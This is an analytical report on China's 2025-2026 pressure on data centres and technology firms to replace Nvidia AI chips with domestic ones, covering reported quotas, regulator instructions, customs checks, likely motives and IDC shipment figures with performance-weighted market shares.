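There is no public sign that the government had adopted the plan by early December 2026, though officials have spoken about the network many times. In mid-May, before the Bloomberg report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres and called for domestic hardware and software to go from usable to easy to use (Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout*, 2026). On 18 June, nine days after the report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, while the NDRC would coordinate and provide policy guidance (China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). This emphasis differed from Bloomberg's account of a network run mostly by state companies and paid for mainly with public money.

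Guo Mingjun, an official at the State Information Center, a research centre under the NDRC, then gave a larger figure. He expected the network to bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mostly from outside the government, according to National Business Daily's *First All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Enters Use* (2026). His total may include the private data centres that Bloomberg's sources left out, which would explain both the higher sum and the different mix of funding. He did not mention a domestic share in the quoted remarks.

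The clearest evidence on the plan's status is an August statement by NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi. He said the commission was working out a special plan or implementation plan for each of the "six networks" of infrastructure that China's leaders endorsed in April 2026, according to Yicai's *Construction of the "Six Networks" Speeds Up* (2026). The networks are for computing, water, electricity, communications, urban pipes and logistics. In late November, Yicai reported that MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC had issued the communications network plan. That plan covers links between computing centres, but the news summary gives no quota for domestic chips. No equivalent plan for the computing network has come to light.

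Other national plans published that autumn also use softer language. CCTV's *100,000-Card Clusters Will Become More and More Common* (2026) reports that MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry, issued on 7 September, calls for greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips. CCTV's detailed summary of the plan gives no percentage. A national plan for digital development, which Yicai summarised in October, calls for faster construction of the computing network. The government may still have approved the 80% share internally, since it has often given instructions on chips without publishing them.

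### What 50%, 100% and 80% measure

The three figures apply to different things, so their order by date does not necessarily mean that Beijing set a quota, tightened it into a ban and then relaxed the ban.

| Report | Domestic share | What it counts | Where it applies | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCMP, August 2025 | Over 50% | Chips | Publicly funded centres, or possibly all centres | In force |
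| Reuters, November 2025 | 100% | AI chips in each project | New projects with any state money | In force, with later-stage projects decided case by case |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | At least 80% | "Technology such as AI chips" | A national network, run mostly by state companies | Early draft |

A data centre could obey the November order but fall short of the draft's 80% domestic share. Suppose a state-funded centre spends 100 million yuan on core technology, with 60 million going to AI chips and 40 million to networking, storage and other equipment. If it buys only domestic chips but imports everything else, it obeys the order, but only 60% of its core technology spending is domestic.

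Conversely, the centre can reach 80% and still break the November order by buying Nvidia chips. If it buys all its other equipment in China, it needs only 40 million yuan of domestic chips to reach 80% and can spend the remaining 20 million on Nvidia chips. Two-thirds of its chip spending is then domestic, which would also satisfy a 50% quota measured by cost.

This calculation assumes that the 80% covers a range of technology and that officials measure it by cost, neither of which is certain. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of core technology, "AI chips included". Trivium China describes the same plan as a network powered by at least 80% domestic chips. If Trivium's wording were right, the draft would allow some of the foreign chips that the November order excluded. Bloomberg's phrase better fits a share of all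 technology, but nobody has published the draft, which would settle the matter.

Even if the quota covered only chips, Beijing might not have relaxed its position. The planned network would connect existing data centres as well as new ones, and many of the existing ones contain Nvidia chips. The network could therefore average 80% domestic chips while every new centre used only domestic ones. Officials may also have allowed for shortages of domestic chips, or the November order may never have applied nationwide. The published accounts fit all of these explanations.

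China Mobile had already announced a plan in October 2025 to build the country's largest AI computing network by 2028 using only domestic chips, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). If it keeps to that plan, an 80% minimum would not affect its choice of chips. The minimum could still affect its choice of other equipment, such as the memory and networking parts that Chinese suppliers find hard to replace.

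### Signs of enforcement and exemptions

Large state-backed projects have continued to open with domestic chips. In August 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the first 100,000-card cluster built entirely with domestic chips had begun running at a national supercomputing network centre in Zhengzhou. China Telecom had also started up a domestic cluster of about 10,000 cards in southern China, according to the same report in National Business Daily. The size of the Zhengzhou cluster is uncertain. Within days Yicai quoted the NDRC's Jiang as saying that 60,000 domestic AI chips were running at the centre. Perhaps operators had not yet switched on every card, or his figure was older.

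These clusters show that state-backed buyers can get domestic chips in large numbers. They are weak evidence that the November order had any effect, because the buyers might have made the same choice without it. China Mobile announced its all-domestic network two weeks before Reuters reported the order. A project that switched from planned Nvidia chips to domestic ones would be much better evidence. The north-western facility comes closest, but only one source described it, and the developer suspended the project instead of switching.

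Indirect evidence suggests that companies felt pressure at about the same time. On 4 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut energy bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. They did so after technology companies complained to regulators about the extra cost of using domestic chips, according to Trivium China's summary. Companies that were free to choose Nvidia chips would have had less reason to complain. But those that complained could have been reacting to instructions aimed at private buyers, or to US restrictions that left few other chips to buy.

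A year later, in November 2026, Guangdong's data bureau and development commission issued a five-year computing plan that encourages computing centres to give priority to domestic chips (Eastmoney's *Guangdong*, 2026). This wording counts slightly against a nationwide ban, since new state-funded projects would need no encouragement if they already had to use only domestic chips. However, the plan also covers private centres, where officials may not have the power to require domestic chips, and a province carrying out an unpublished national order might well avoid repeating it in a public document.

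Northwestern Polytechnical University reportedly obtained several H200s, which would mean that a publicly funded institution still had access to foreign AI chips. But a few chips at a university may not count as a new data-centre project, and the university may have acquired them before the order or without permission.

No named project is publicly known to have received an exemption. Officials could grant one under the rule for projects more than 30% complete, and they would not need to announce it. Beijing could also quietly relax the whole order, as Trivium China pointed out. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether officials had withdrawn the order, made an exception or failed to enforce it.

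Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force and gives no withdrawal date. The entry relies on the Reuters report, so it does not independently confirm the order. It uses the report's publication date as the date the order took effect, and was last updated that same day.

### What two unnamed sources can establish

The 30% threshold is one reason to take the Reuters report seriously. Its two sources are unlikely to have invented the same number, so they had probably seen or heard the same instruction. But both could have attended the same provincial meeting or read the same notice, and Reuters would then have heard any mistake in the instruction twice. Reuters described them only as familiar with the matter, so they could have worked for the government, a developer or a chip supplier. A supplier of domestic chips would gain if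 buyers believed the ban was strict.

Their agreement makes it likely that officials gave some developers an order of this kind, but it doesn't show how widely they applied it. The sources told Reuters it was unclear whether the guidance covered the whole country or only certain provinces, and they did not identify the regulators behind it. The CAC and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters' questions, which is weak evidence either way because Chinese agencies often ignore such requests.

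The evidence for the other two reports is weaker. The SCMP relied on one adviser for its claim that the quota was nationwide. Bloomberg's sources described a proposal, so the final plan may omit the 80% share even if they described the draft accurately. Articles that repeat any of these stories without adding their own reporting do not make them more reliable. The Standard, for example, carried a Reuters article on Bloomberg's story, but Reuters did not confirm the plan and got no immediate response from the NDRC or the telecoms companies.

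The text of the November notice, with the name of the issuing body, would settle most of the uncertainty about its wording. Evidence from companies could show whether officials enforced it. For example, a listed developer might tell investors that it had cancelled an order for Nvidia chips on official instructions, a public buyer might withdraw a tender and reissue it for domestic chips, or a supplier might sue over a cancelled contract and force the buyer to explain why. One such case would confirm enforcement in one place, and similar cases in several provinces would suggest a national policy. A new state-funded project that openly installed Nvidia chips would be evidence of an exemption or narrower coverage.

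The order's legal form is also unknown. Reuters called it guidance and a directive, and wrote that regulators had "ordered" data centres to comply. Officials could have made domestic chips a condition of funding, required them when approving investments, or telephoned developers. The form matters most to private companies, because if the rule depended only on state money, a company planning a new data centre could turn down subsidies and keep buying Nvidia chips. Turning down subsidies may not have worked for the largest companies. Regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres, according to two employees who spoke to the technology news site The Information (LexisNexis' *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*). The reported ban did not depend on whether a site had received state funding.

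## Reported instructions to private technology companies in 2025

ByteDance pays for its own data centres, so officials could not control its choice of chips by attaching conditions to state money. The reported ban on ByteDance's use of Nvidia chips followed four months of pressure from several agencies on private technology companies. Officials published only the two steps aimed at Nvidia itself, and almost everything known about the instructions to Nvidia's customers comes from unnamed sources.

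### July: the H20 security summons

On 21 July 2025, about a week after Washington agreed to let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip resume, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain "backdoors", hidden features that let a manufacturer control a device remotely or collect its data. The ministry, an intelligence agency, suggested that people in key confidential posts could use domestic chips and operating systems, according to *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

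Ten days later the CAC summoned Nvidia. It said in a public notice that serious security problems in the company's chips had come to light, and told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting material. As grounds, the CAC said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in advanced chips sold abroad, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. An English report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried by China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), was more cautious and described the risks as alleged.

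Neither of the CAC's grounds is direct evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The lawmakers' bill, the Chips Security Act, aimed to add location checks to controlled chips, which would be unnecessary if they all had them already. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, could offer the CAC better support. It recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features", and the word "existing" implies that some advanced chips could already report where they were. But the recommendation does not name the H20 or mention remote shutdown.

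Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also argued that nobody should build such features into chips, which put it at odds with some American policymakers as well as the CAC. Nvidia would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, so its denial proves little, but the CAC has not published any technical evidence of one. Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, defended the summons as normal international practice, but even he said only what would follow "if" the chips had backdoor risks (CTILS's *Experts*, 2025).

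A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, a company that refuses to fix security defects in its products faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron faced was the greater threat, though the CAC did not mention one in its notice.

### August: three accounts of the pressure on buyers

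By 12 August 2025, three news organisations had reported that officials were also pressing Nvidia's customers, but they disagreed about how hard. Reuters gave the mildest account, which Deccan Chronicle published as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. Three sources told Reuters that the CAC and other agencies had called in companies including Tencent and ByteDance to ask why they needed the H20 when they could buy from domestic suppliers. Officials had also met Baidu and some smaller companies. The sources said nobody had ordered the companies to stop buying.

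Bloomberg described notices that went further and discouraged use of the H20. It also reported that the guidance affected AI chips from AMD, although it was unclear whether any notice named AMD's chip for China, the MI308. The Information reported that, at a meeting with more than a dozen technology companies, the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all purchases of Nvidia chips. Reuters could not immediately confirm either report.

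The Financial Times later supported the claim that some companies had been ordered to stop. According to Notebookcheck's summary of its report, the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. Fudzilla, summarising the same report, wrote that MIIT had reinforced the CAC's warnings more privately and that the NDRC had added its own message.

These accounts could all be accurate if the agencies used different words, or if they were stricter with the largest buyers. Companies may also have understood the same meeting differently. If a regulator asked why a company needed a foreign chip, for example, some managers may have taken the question as an order not to buy it.

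A few weeks later, on 4 September, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia chips and had not received an order to stop buying them, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. The article, BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), relied on four people with knowledge of purchasing discussions. Two of them said that companies wanted reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders. Companies might ask this during a temporary freeze, but would have little reason to if they thought the H20 was permanently off limits. Officials had probably discouraged purchases strongly and told some companies to hold back new orders, without ruling out later purchases.

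It is hard to tell how much business the August guidance stopped, because Nvidia was not yet shipping the H20. It had received some American export licences for the chip, but shipments were delayed while it settled how to pay Washington its share of the revenue. Buyers also had a commercial reason to wait. Nvidia was planning a stronger chip for China, the B30A, at about twice the H20's price of $10,000 to $12,000. One source said the B30A would be up to six times as powerful, which would cut the price per unit of computing power by up to two-thirds. Washington had not approved the B30A, so buyers who waited for it risked getting neither chip.

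### September: the competition finding and the RTX Pro 6000D

On 15 September 2025 China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law and the conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox (CGTN's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025)). The regulator had previously spoken only of "suspected" violations (MLex's *China announces escalation of Nvidia probe during US trade talks in Spain* (2025)). Its short statement did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong.

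According to *NVIDIA 10-K FY2025* (2026), Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, the preliminary finding concerned the company's compliance with US export controls, which required it to sell degraded products in China. Nvidia could not have avoided such a violation without breaking US law.

The finding gave the regulator leverage over Nvidia but did not restrict what Chinese companies could buy. Fines under the law run from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales, according to *China says preliminary probe shows Nvidia violated anti-monopoly law* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia's revenue from China had been $17 billion, or 13% of its total. A fine could therefore range from $170 million to $1.7 billion if the regulator counted only Chinese sales, or from about $1.3 billion to $13 billion if it counted worldwide sales. Lian Jye Su,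 an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, thought Nvidia might also have to sell chips in China without Mellanox technology. Nvidia still described penalties as possible in its annual report five months later.

Two days after the finding, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and were already testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after hearing from the CAC (Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025)). Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave the same account from people familiar with the matter. This makes the instruction the best supported of those that were not published,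 though some of the same people may have spoken to both the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

The scope of the order is less certain. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips but then removed the word, according to the correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October the newspaper again wrote that the CAC had told companies to end orders and tests of "all Nvidia products". It is safer to say that the order covered the RTX Pro 6000D, since both newsrooms' September accounts name only that chip. The difference may have been small in practice, because officials were already discouraging the H20 and an order against the RTX Pro 6000D left little that Nvidia could legally sell to large Chinese data centres.

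The order may also have stopped fewer purchases than the planned numbers suggest. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was lukewarm and that some major technology companies had decided against buying it. Bloomberg described the product as a workstation chip that buyers could repurpose for AI.

On 18 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied the order reported by the Financial Times, and referred the reporter who asked about it to the "competent authorities". He added that China opposed discriminatory measures against particular countries in trade and technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025*, 2025). Asked about the news, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed. He did not dispute the report, but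 he offered no evidence of his own.

### October and November: port checks and the ByteDance ban

In October 2025 three people told the Financial Times that customs officers had been strictly checking chip shipments at major ports for several weeks. The checks were at first meant to ensure that companies stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. One of the three said that officers had since extended them to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* describes the checks as a joint effort with the CAC. Customs officials did not respond to the newspaper and did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports*).

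Customs had previously done little to stop AI chips as long as importers paid the duty. The Financial Times had estimated smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in the three months from May 2025. Two of its sources said some officers were now also looking for false declarations on past shipments, which would give them grounds to pursue an importer even without a published ban on Nvidia chips. As part of the same campaign, the authorities investigated the American trading company Tower Research over alleged smuggling of hardware, including advanced chips.

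When Chinese customs officers intercepted smuggled chips during the wider checks, they helped enforce American export controls that their own government opposed. If fewer top Nvidia chips reached Chinese data centres that autumn, both governments may have contributed.

The ByteDance ban became public in November, three weeks or less after Reuters reported the order to state-funded projects. The Information wrote that regulators had blocked the company "in recent months" from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, so the ban may date from early autumn or before. Its sources were two ByteDance employees, who may have known how the ban affected their company without knowing whether competitors faced the same ban. Neither the regulator's identity nor the form of the instruction is public.

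Three people with direct knowledge of ByteDance's purchases told The Information that it had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company. It had hoarded them for fear that Washington would cut off supply. The Information concluded that ByteDance now had chips it could not use. That may be too strong, since the reported ban covers only new data centres and ByteDance could perhaps install some of the chips in existing ones. ByteDance did not immediately comment. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the regulatory landscape did not allow it to offer a competitive data-centre chip in China, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. The spokesperson could have meant American rules as easily as Chinese ones, so the remark does not confirm the ban.

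### How the instructions hardened

| When (2025) | Agency | Addressed to | Product | Reported wording | Evidence | Official or company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | CAC | Nvidia | H20 | Summons to explain security risks | Public notice | Nvidia denied any backdoor |
| By 12 August | CAC and others | Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, smaller companies | H20 | Request to justify purchases | Three people, Deccan Chronicle | No immediate reply from the CAC |
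| By 12 August | Unnamed authorities | A range of companies | H20, possibly AMD chips | Discouragement | Unnamed people, Bloomberg | None known |
| By 12 August | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | All Nvidia chips | Order to suspend purchases | The Information's report, which Reuters could not confirm | None known |
| 15 September | Competition regulator | Nvidia | None named | Preliminary finding of a violation | Public statement | No immediate reply from Nvidia |
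| Mid-September | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | RTX Pro 6000D | Order to stop testing and cancel orders | Three people, Reuters; unnamed people, Bloomberg | Foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied it |
| September to October | Customs | Importers | H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, then all advanced chips | Strict inspections | Three people, one for the extension, Financial Times | No reply from customs |
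| Reported in November | Unnamed regulators | ByteDance | Nvidia chips in new data centres | Ban on use | Two employees, The Information | No immediate reply from ByteDance |

The later measures closed gaps left by the earlier ones. At first, officials only discouraged companies from ordering the chips, so companies could go ahead with their orders until the CAC told them to cancel. Companies that ignored the CAC or bought from smugglers could still lose their chips at the border. Neither measure affected chips already stockpiled, but a ban on using them in new data centres made them less valuable.

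Events may have been less orderly than the reported sequence suggests. If The Information was right, the CAC had by early August already ordered the biggest buyers to suspend purchases, and the September order mainly extended this to a new product. However, the Financial Times described the September order as stronger than the H20 guidance. The September order is the clearest case of the instructions becoming stricter, because two news organisations reported that companies had to cancel existing purchase orders, which none of the August accounts mentions.

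Private companies had more freedom than state-funded projects. The November order covered every foreign AI chip in a state-funded project and could require developers to remove chips they had already installed. Officials dealt with private companies one product at a time and mostly restricted new purchases. No report describes an order to remove Nvidia chips from a private company's running data centres. The ByteDance ban was the closest to the state-funded rule because it applied to new sites and to Nvidia chips in general, but it reportedly covered only one company and one supplier. ByteDance could in principle still have used AMD chips, although AMD also needed Washington's permission to sell them.

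A developer that disobeyed the order on state-funded data centres could lose its funding or its approval, while no report mentions a penalty for a private company that kept buying Nvidia chips. But such a company depended on regulators for much of its other business, and DiDi's experience in 2021 showed what could happen after a company disregarded an informal instruction.

### Explanations for the pressure

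One explanation for the instructions is that American officials gave offence. On 15 July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States wanted China to keep using America's fourth-best AI chip, and spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The word was a sensitive one in China, which Britain had forced to legalise opium (Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*). The Financial Times reported that senior officials found the remarks "insulting" and that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT then stepped up their efforts together (Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*).

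The timing is consistent with a reaction to Lutnick's insult, but his remarks also gave Chinese officials a substantive reason to oppose H20 sales. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly argued that the sales would hold back Huawei's growth in China. Officials who wanted Huawei to grow could reasonably have opposed the sales for that reason, even without the insult. A source close to the regulators told the Financial Times that the speech gave them "one more reason" to promote Chinese chips, which implies that they already had others. Anger in July also does not easily explain why officials were still adding restrictions in the autumn.

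Officials publicly gave security as their reason. They had some grounds for concern even if the H20 had no backdoor. One of Reuters' August sources said officials were worried that documents Nvidia had asked customers to submit for US government review could contain client data. The notices Bloomberg described were strictest about government and security work, which is consistent with a concern about spying.

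The rest of the campaign fits a security motive less well. Officials asked companies why they did not buy from Chinese suppliers, which is an industrial policy question. The CAC published no security finding against the RTX Pro 6000D before telling companies to cancel their orders. It also reportedly let private data centres keep running the H20s they already had, although a backdoor in those would be at least as dangerous as one in new chips. Officials may have thought that removing them would cost too much, or that the risk was tolerable outside sensitive work. The security concerns may well have been sincere, but they do not explain why officials targeted some chips and not others.

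Bargaining with Washington best explains the competition finding against Nvidia. The regulator announced it during US-Chinese trade talks in Madrid, three days after the US put 23 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Digital Watch's *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*, the regulator had held the finding back to gain leverage in the talks. Bessent complained of "poor timing" and said the two sides had discussed the finding in Madrid (Reuters' *China Says Nvidia Violated Anti-Monopoly Law*). Zhengyuan Bo, a partner at the research company Plenum, saw it as a warning over export controls, not an attempt to drive Nvidia out of China.

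The H20 had already come up in trade diplomacy in July, when a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry answered a question about it by referring to an agreement reached in London. Under that agreement, China was approving exports of controlled goods and the US was lifting restrictions in return (GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to questions from reporters* (2025)). But the ministry denied that Washington had approved the H20 at China's request, according to Geopolitechs. By playing down its interest in the H20, Beijing could avoid making concessions to get it, and might hope to be offered a better chip. On 11 August, the day before the first reports of pressure on buyers, President Trump had suggested that he might allow a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

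The state-funded order suggests that the instructions to buyers were not mainly a bargaining tool. Reuters reported it in early November, when China and the United States had paused their trade dispute and their presidents had just met. Officials using the instructions as leverage should have eased them by then. The ByteDance ban is weaker evidence because regulators may have imposed it before the pause. Private instructions are also poorly suited to bargaining, since the US government learns of them only if someone talks to the press. Chinese officials could have counted on leaks, but they would then have had less reason to avoid confirming the instructions.

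Protecting domestic chipmakers explains more of the pattern. Companies tested Huawei and Cambricon chips more intensively after Washington cut off the H20 in April, and the results contributed to a rethink, according to Fudzilla's summary of the Financial Times report. By October senior officials had concluded that domestic chips were comparable with those Nvidia made for China, the Financial Times reported. China also aimed to triple its output of advanced chips in 2026. The aim of protecting domestic chipmakers would explain why officials objected to the H20 in 2025 after letting companies buy it the year before. It also fits their focus on Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, which were the easiest for Chinese suppliers to replace.

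Buyers disagreed with the officials' assessment. The four people who spoke to Reuters in September about purchasing said that Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough chips, and three others in engineering roles said that Nvidia's worked better. An immediate ban on all Nvidia chips could therefore have slowed the AI companies that Beijing also wanted to succeed. Officials who wanted to help domestic suppliers without causing a shortage had good reason to start with questions and discouragement and become stricter as they gained confidence in Chinese chips. They may have become confident too early, and if so, this hurt companies such as ByteDance that had to fill new data centres with whatever domestic chips they could get.

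## Shipment counts for 2025 and forecasts for 2026

Nvidia shipped more AI chips in China in 2025 than all Chinese suppliers combined, according to the market research company IDC, even though officials spent much of the year telling companies not to buy Nvidia's. Its lead shrank quickly in the first half of 2026. Other research companies disagree with IDC about the size of the lead, and Nvidia's chief executive has put the company's share at zero.

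### IDC's count for 2025

Pan and Chen (2026) described IDC's report in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks*, published by Reuters on 1 April 2026. Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese vendors together shipped about 4 million cards in China in 2025. Reuters gave only percentages of the Chinese total for Hygon, MetaX and the Shanghai chip designer Iluvatar CoreX, so the table's card counts for these three and for the remaining vendors are calculated from those percentages.

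| Supplier | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of all cards | Share of Chinese vendors' cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | – |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – |
| All Chinese vendors | 1.65 million | 41% | 100% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 7% |
| Hygon | About 83,000 | 2% | 5% |
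| MetaX | About 66,000 | 2% | 4% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | About 50,000 | 1% | 3% |
| Other Chinese vendors | About 140,000 | 4% | 9% |

T-Head and Kunlunxin supplied almost a quarter of the domestic cards. Some of these probably went to their parent companies, so their sales are weaker evidence of open competition with Nvidia than Huawei's or Cambricon's.

A later IDC report gives enough data to split Nvidia's and Huawei's 2025 shipments into halves. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in China between January and June 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 1 million for the second half.

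| Cards shipped in China | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | About 1 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | Over 300,000 | Up to about 510,000 | 572,000 |

If IDC counted the same products in both reports, Nvidia's shipments fell by roughly a fifth within 2025 and then by about a third. Huawei's biggest jump came in the second half of 2025.

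Evidence from before 2025 is weaker. ChinaTechNews's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before US export controls. This is the company's own claim, and Huang did not explain how he calculated it. An older article, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had already lost first place in China after releasing the H20. IDC's count for 2025 makes that hard to believe, at least by number of cards.

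### Nvidia's share: 55% or zero

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had gone from 95% to zero. He was describing the company's position that autumn, while IDC's 55% covers the whole year. Chinese buyers could order the H20 freely until Washington required a licence in April, and some were stockpiling it. Three months of heavy sales could give Nvidia a large share for the year even if it was selling nothing by autumn.

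The difference in timing cannot be the whole explanation, because IDC's figures imply that about a million Nvidia cards reached buyers in the second half of the year. One possible reason is a delay in counting. Reuters described IDC's data as covering the AI server market. If IDC counts a card when a server maker delivers the finished machine, H20s that Nvidia sold before April could appear in the figures months later.

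IDC may also count cheaper products that Huang leaves out when he talks about AI chips, such as workstation cards that buyers use for AI. The 2.2 million cards were probably not all H20s. At $10,000 each, the low end of the H20's price range, they would have cost $22 billion, well above Nvidia's $17 billion in revenue from all its products in China in its 2025 fiscal year.

The 2026 figures raise the same question. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% share in the first half of 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300, two of its most advanced chips, according to Phoenix's *Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%* (2026). The H200 can account for only a small part. Nvidia had begun delivering it to Chinese customers, but an executive said it brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue, according to Eastmoney's *Huawei's AI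 Chip Shipments in China Close In on Nvidia's* (2026). Even at the H20's much lower price, 678,000 cards would have brought in $6.8 billion, which would be less than 1% only if Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded $680 billion, far more than it earns.

Both Nvidia and Huawei have reasons to give a low figure for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Huang argues that US export controls have forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, and a share of zero makes the loss look total. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was very hard to calculate, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it, based on the data Huawei could collect. IDC counted 106,000 more cards for Nvidia than for Huawei in the first half of the year. Xu may have been right about the summer, which IDC's count did not cover, or Huawei's data may have missed cards that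 IDC found.

Huang's and IDC's claims are compatible if Huang meant new, official sales of advanced data-centre chips and IDC counted a wider range of Nvidia cards arriving over the whole year. IDC's figure is the better guide to how much Nvidia hardware Chinese buyers received, while Huang's is closer to what Nvidia itself could sell them after April 2025.

### Grey-market chips

Smuggled chips could affect the count in either direction, and Reuters' account does not explain how IDC treats them. Adding up Nvidia's official deliveries to China will miss them. A survey of server makers and data centres may find many of them, though buyers have little reason to admit to owning them.

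Nvidia cannot legally sell the B200 in China, so any B200s in IDC's total must have come through the grey market. A breakdown by product would also show whether IDC counts smuggled chips.

The Financial Times estimated that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in three months of 2025, which gives a rough idea of the possible error in IDC's count. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, that is 40,000 chips in three months, or 160,000 a year at the same pace. If IDC missed all of them, Nvidia's true share in 2025 was 57% instead of 55%. If IDC included them, Nvidia's share without smuggled chips was 53%. The grey market would have to be several times larger to change the shares of cards substantially. Smuggling has a greater effect on shares of computing power, because smugglers concentrate on the most powerful chips.

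Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which counts of shipments to China leave out. Domestic chips therefore make up a smaller share of the computing power Chinese companies use than of the cards shipped to China.

### Weighting the count by performance

To give stronger chips more weight, multiply each vendor's number of cards, n, by the performance of one card, p, and divide the result by the total for all vendors:

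vendor's share = (n × p) ÷ (sum of n × p for all vendors)

The result depends on which kind of performance p stands for. The example below compares only Nvidia and Huawei, and assumes that all of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were H20s and all of Huawei's 812,000 were Ascend 910Cs, its strongest chip on sale in 2025. Both assumptions are certainly too simple, since Huawei also sold the weaker 910B and Nvidia's total probably included other products. The shares are illustrative because the product mix behind IDC's figures is not public.

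According to the companies' published specifications, the H20 does 148 trillion calculations per second (teraFLOPS) at 16-bit precision, which is common in AI work, and its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second. The 910C is rated at 800 teraFLOPS, and its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second.

| Measure | Nvidia, n × p | Huawei, n × p | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 2.2 million | 0.81 million | 73% | 27% |
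| Arithmetic speed | 326 exaFLOPS | 650 exaFLOPS | 33% | 67% |
| Memory bandwidth | 8.8 million TB/s | 2.6 million TB/s | 77% | 23% |

Huawei moves from a distant second to a clear first when p is arithmetic speed, but falls back when p is memory bandwidth, because the H20 has weak arithmetic and fast memory. The arithmetic comparison is more relevant to training, while the bandwidth comparison is usually more relevant to inference.

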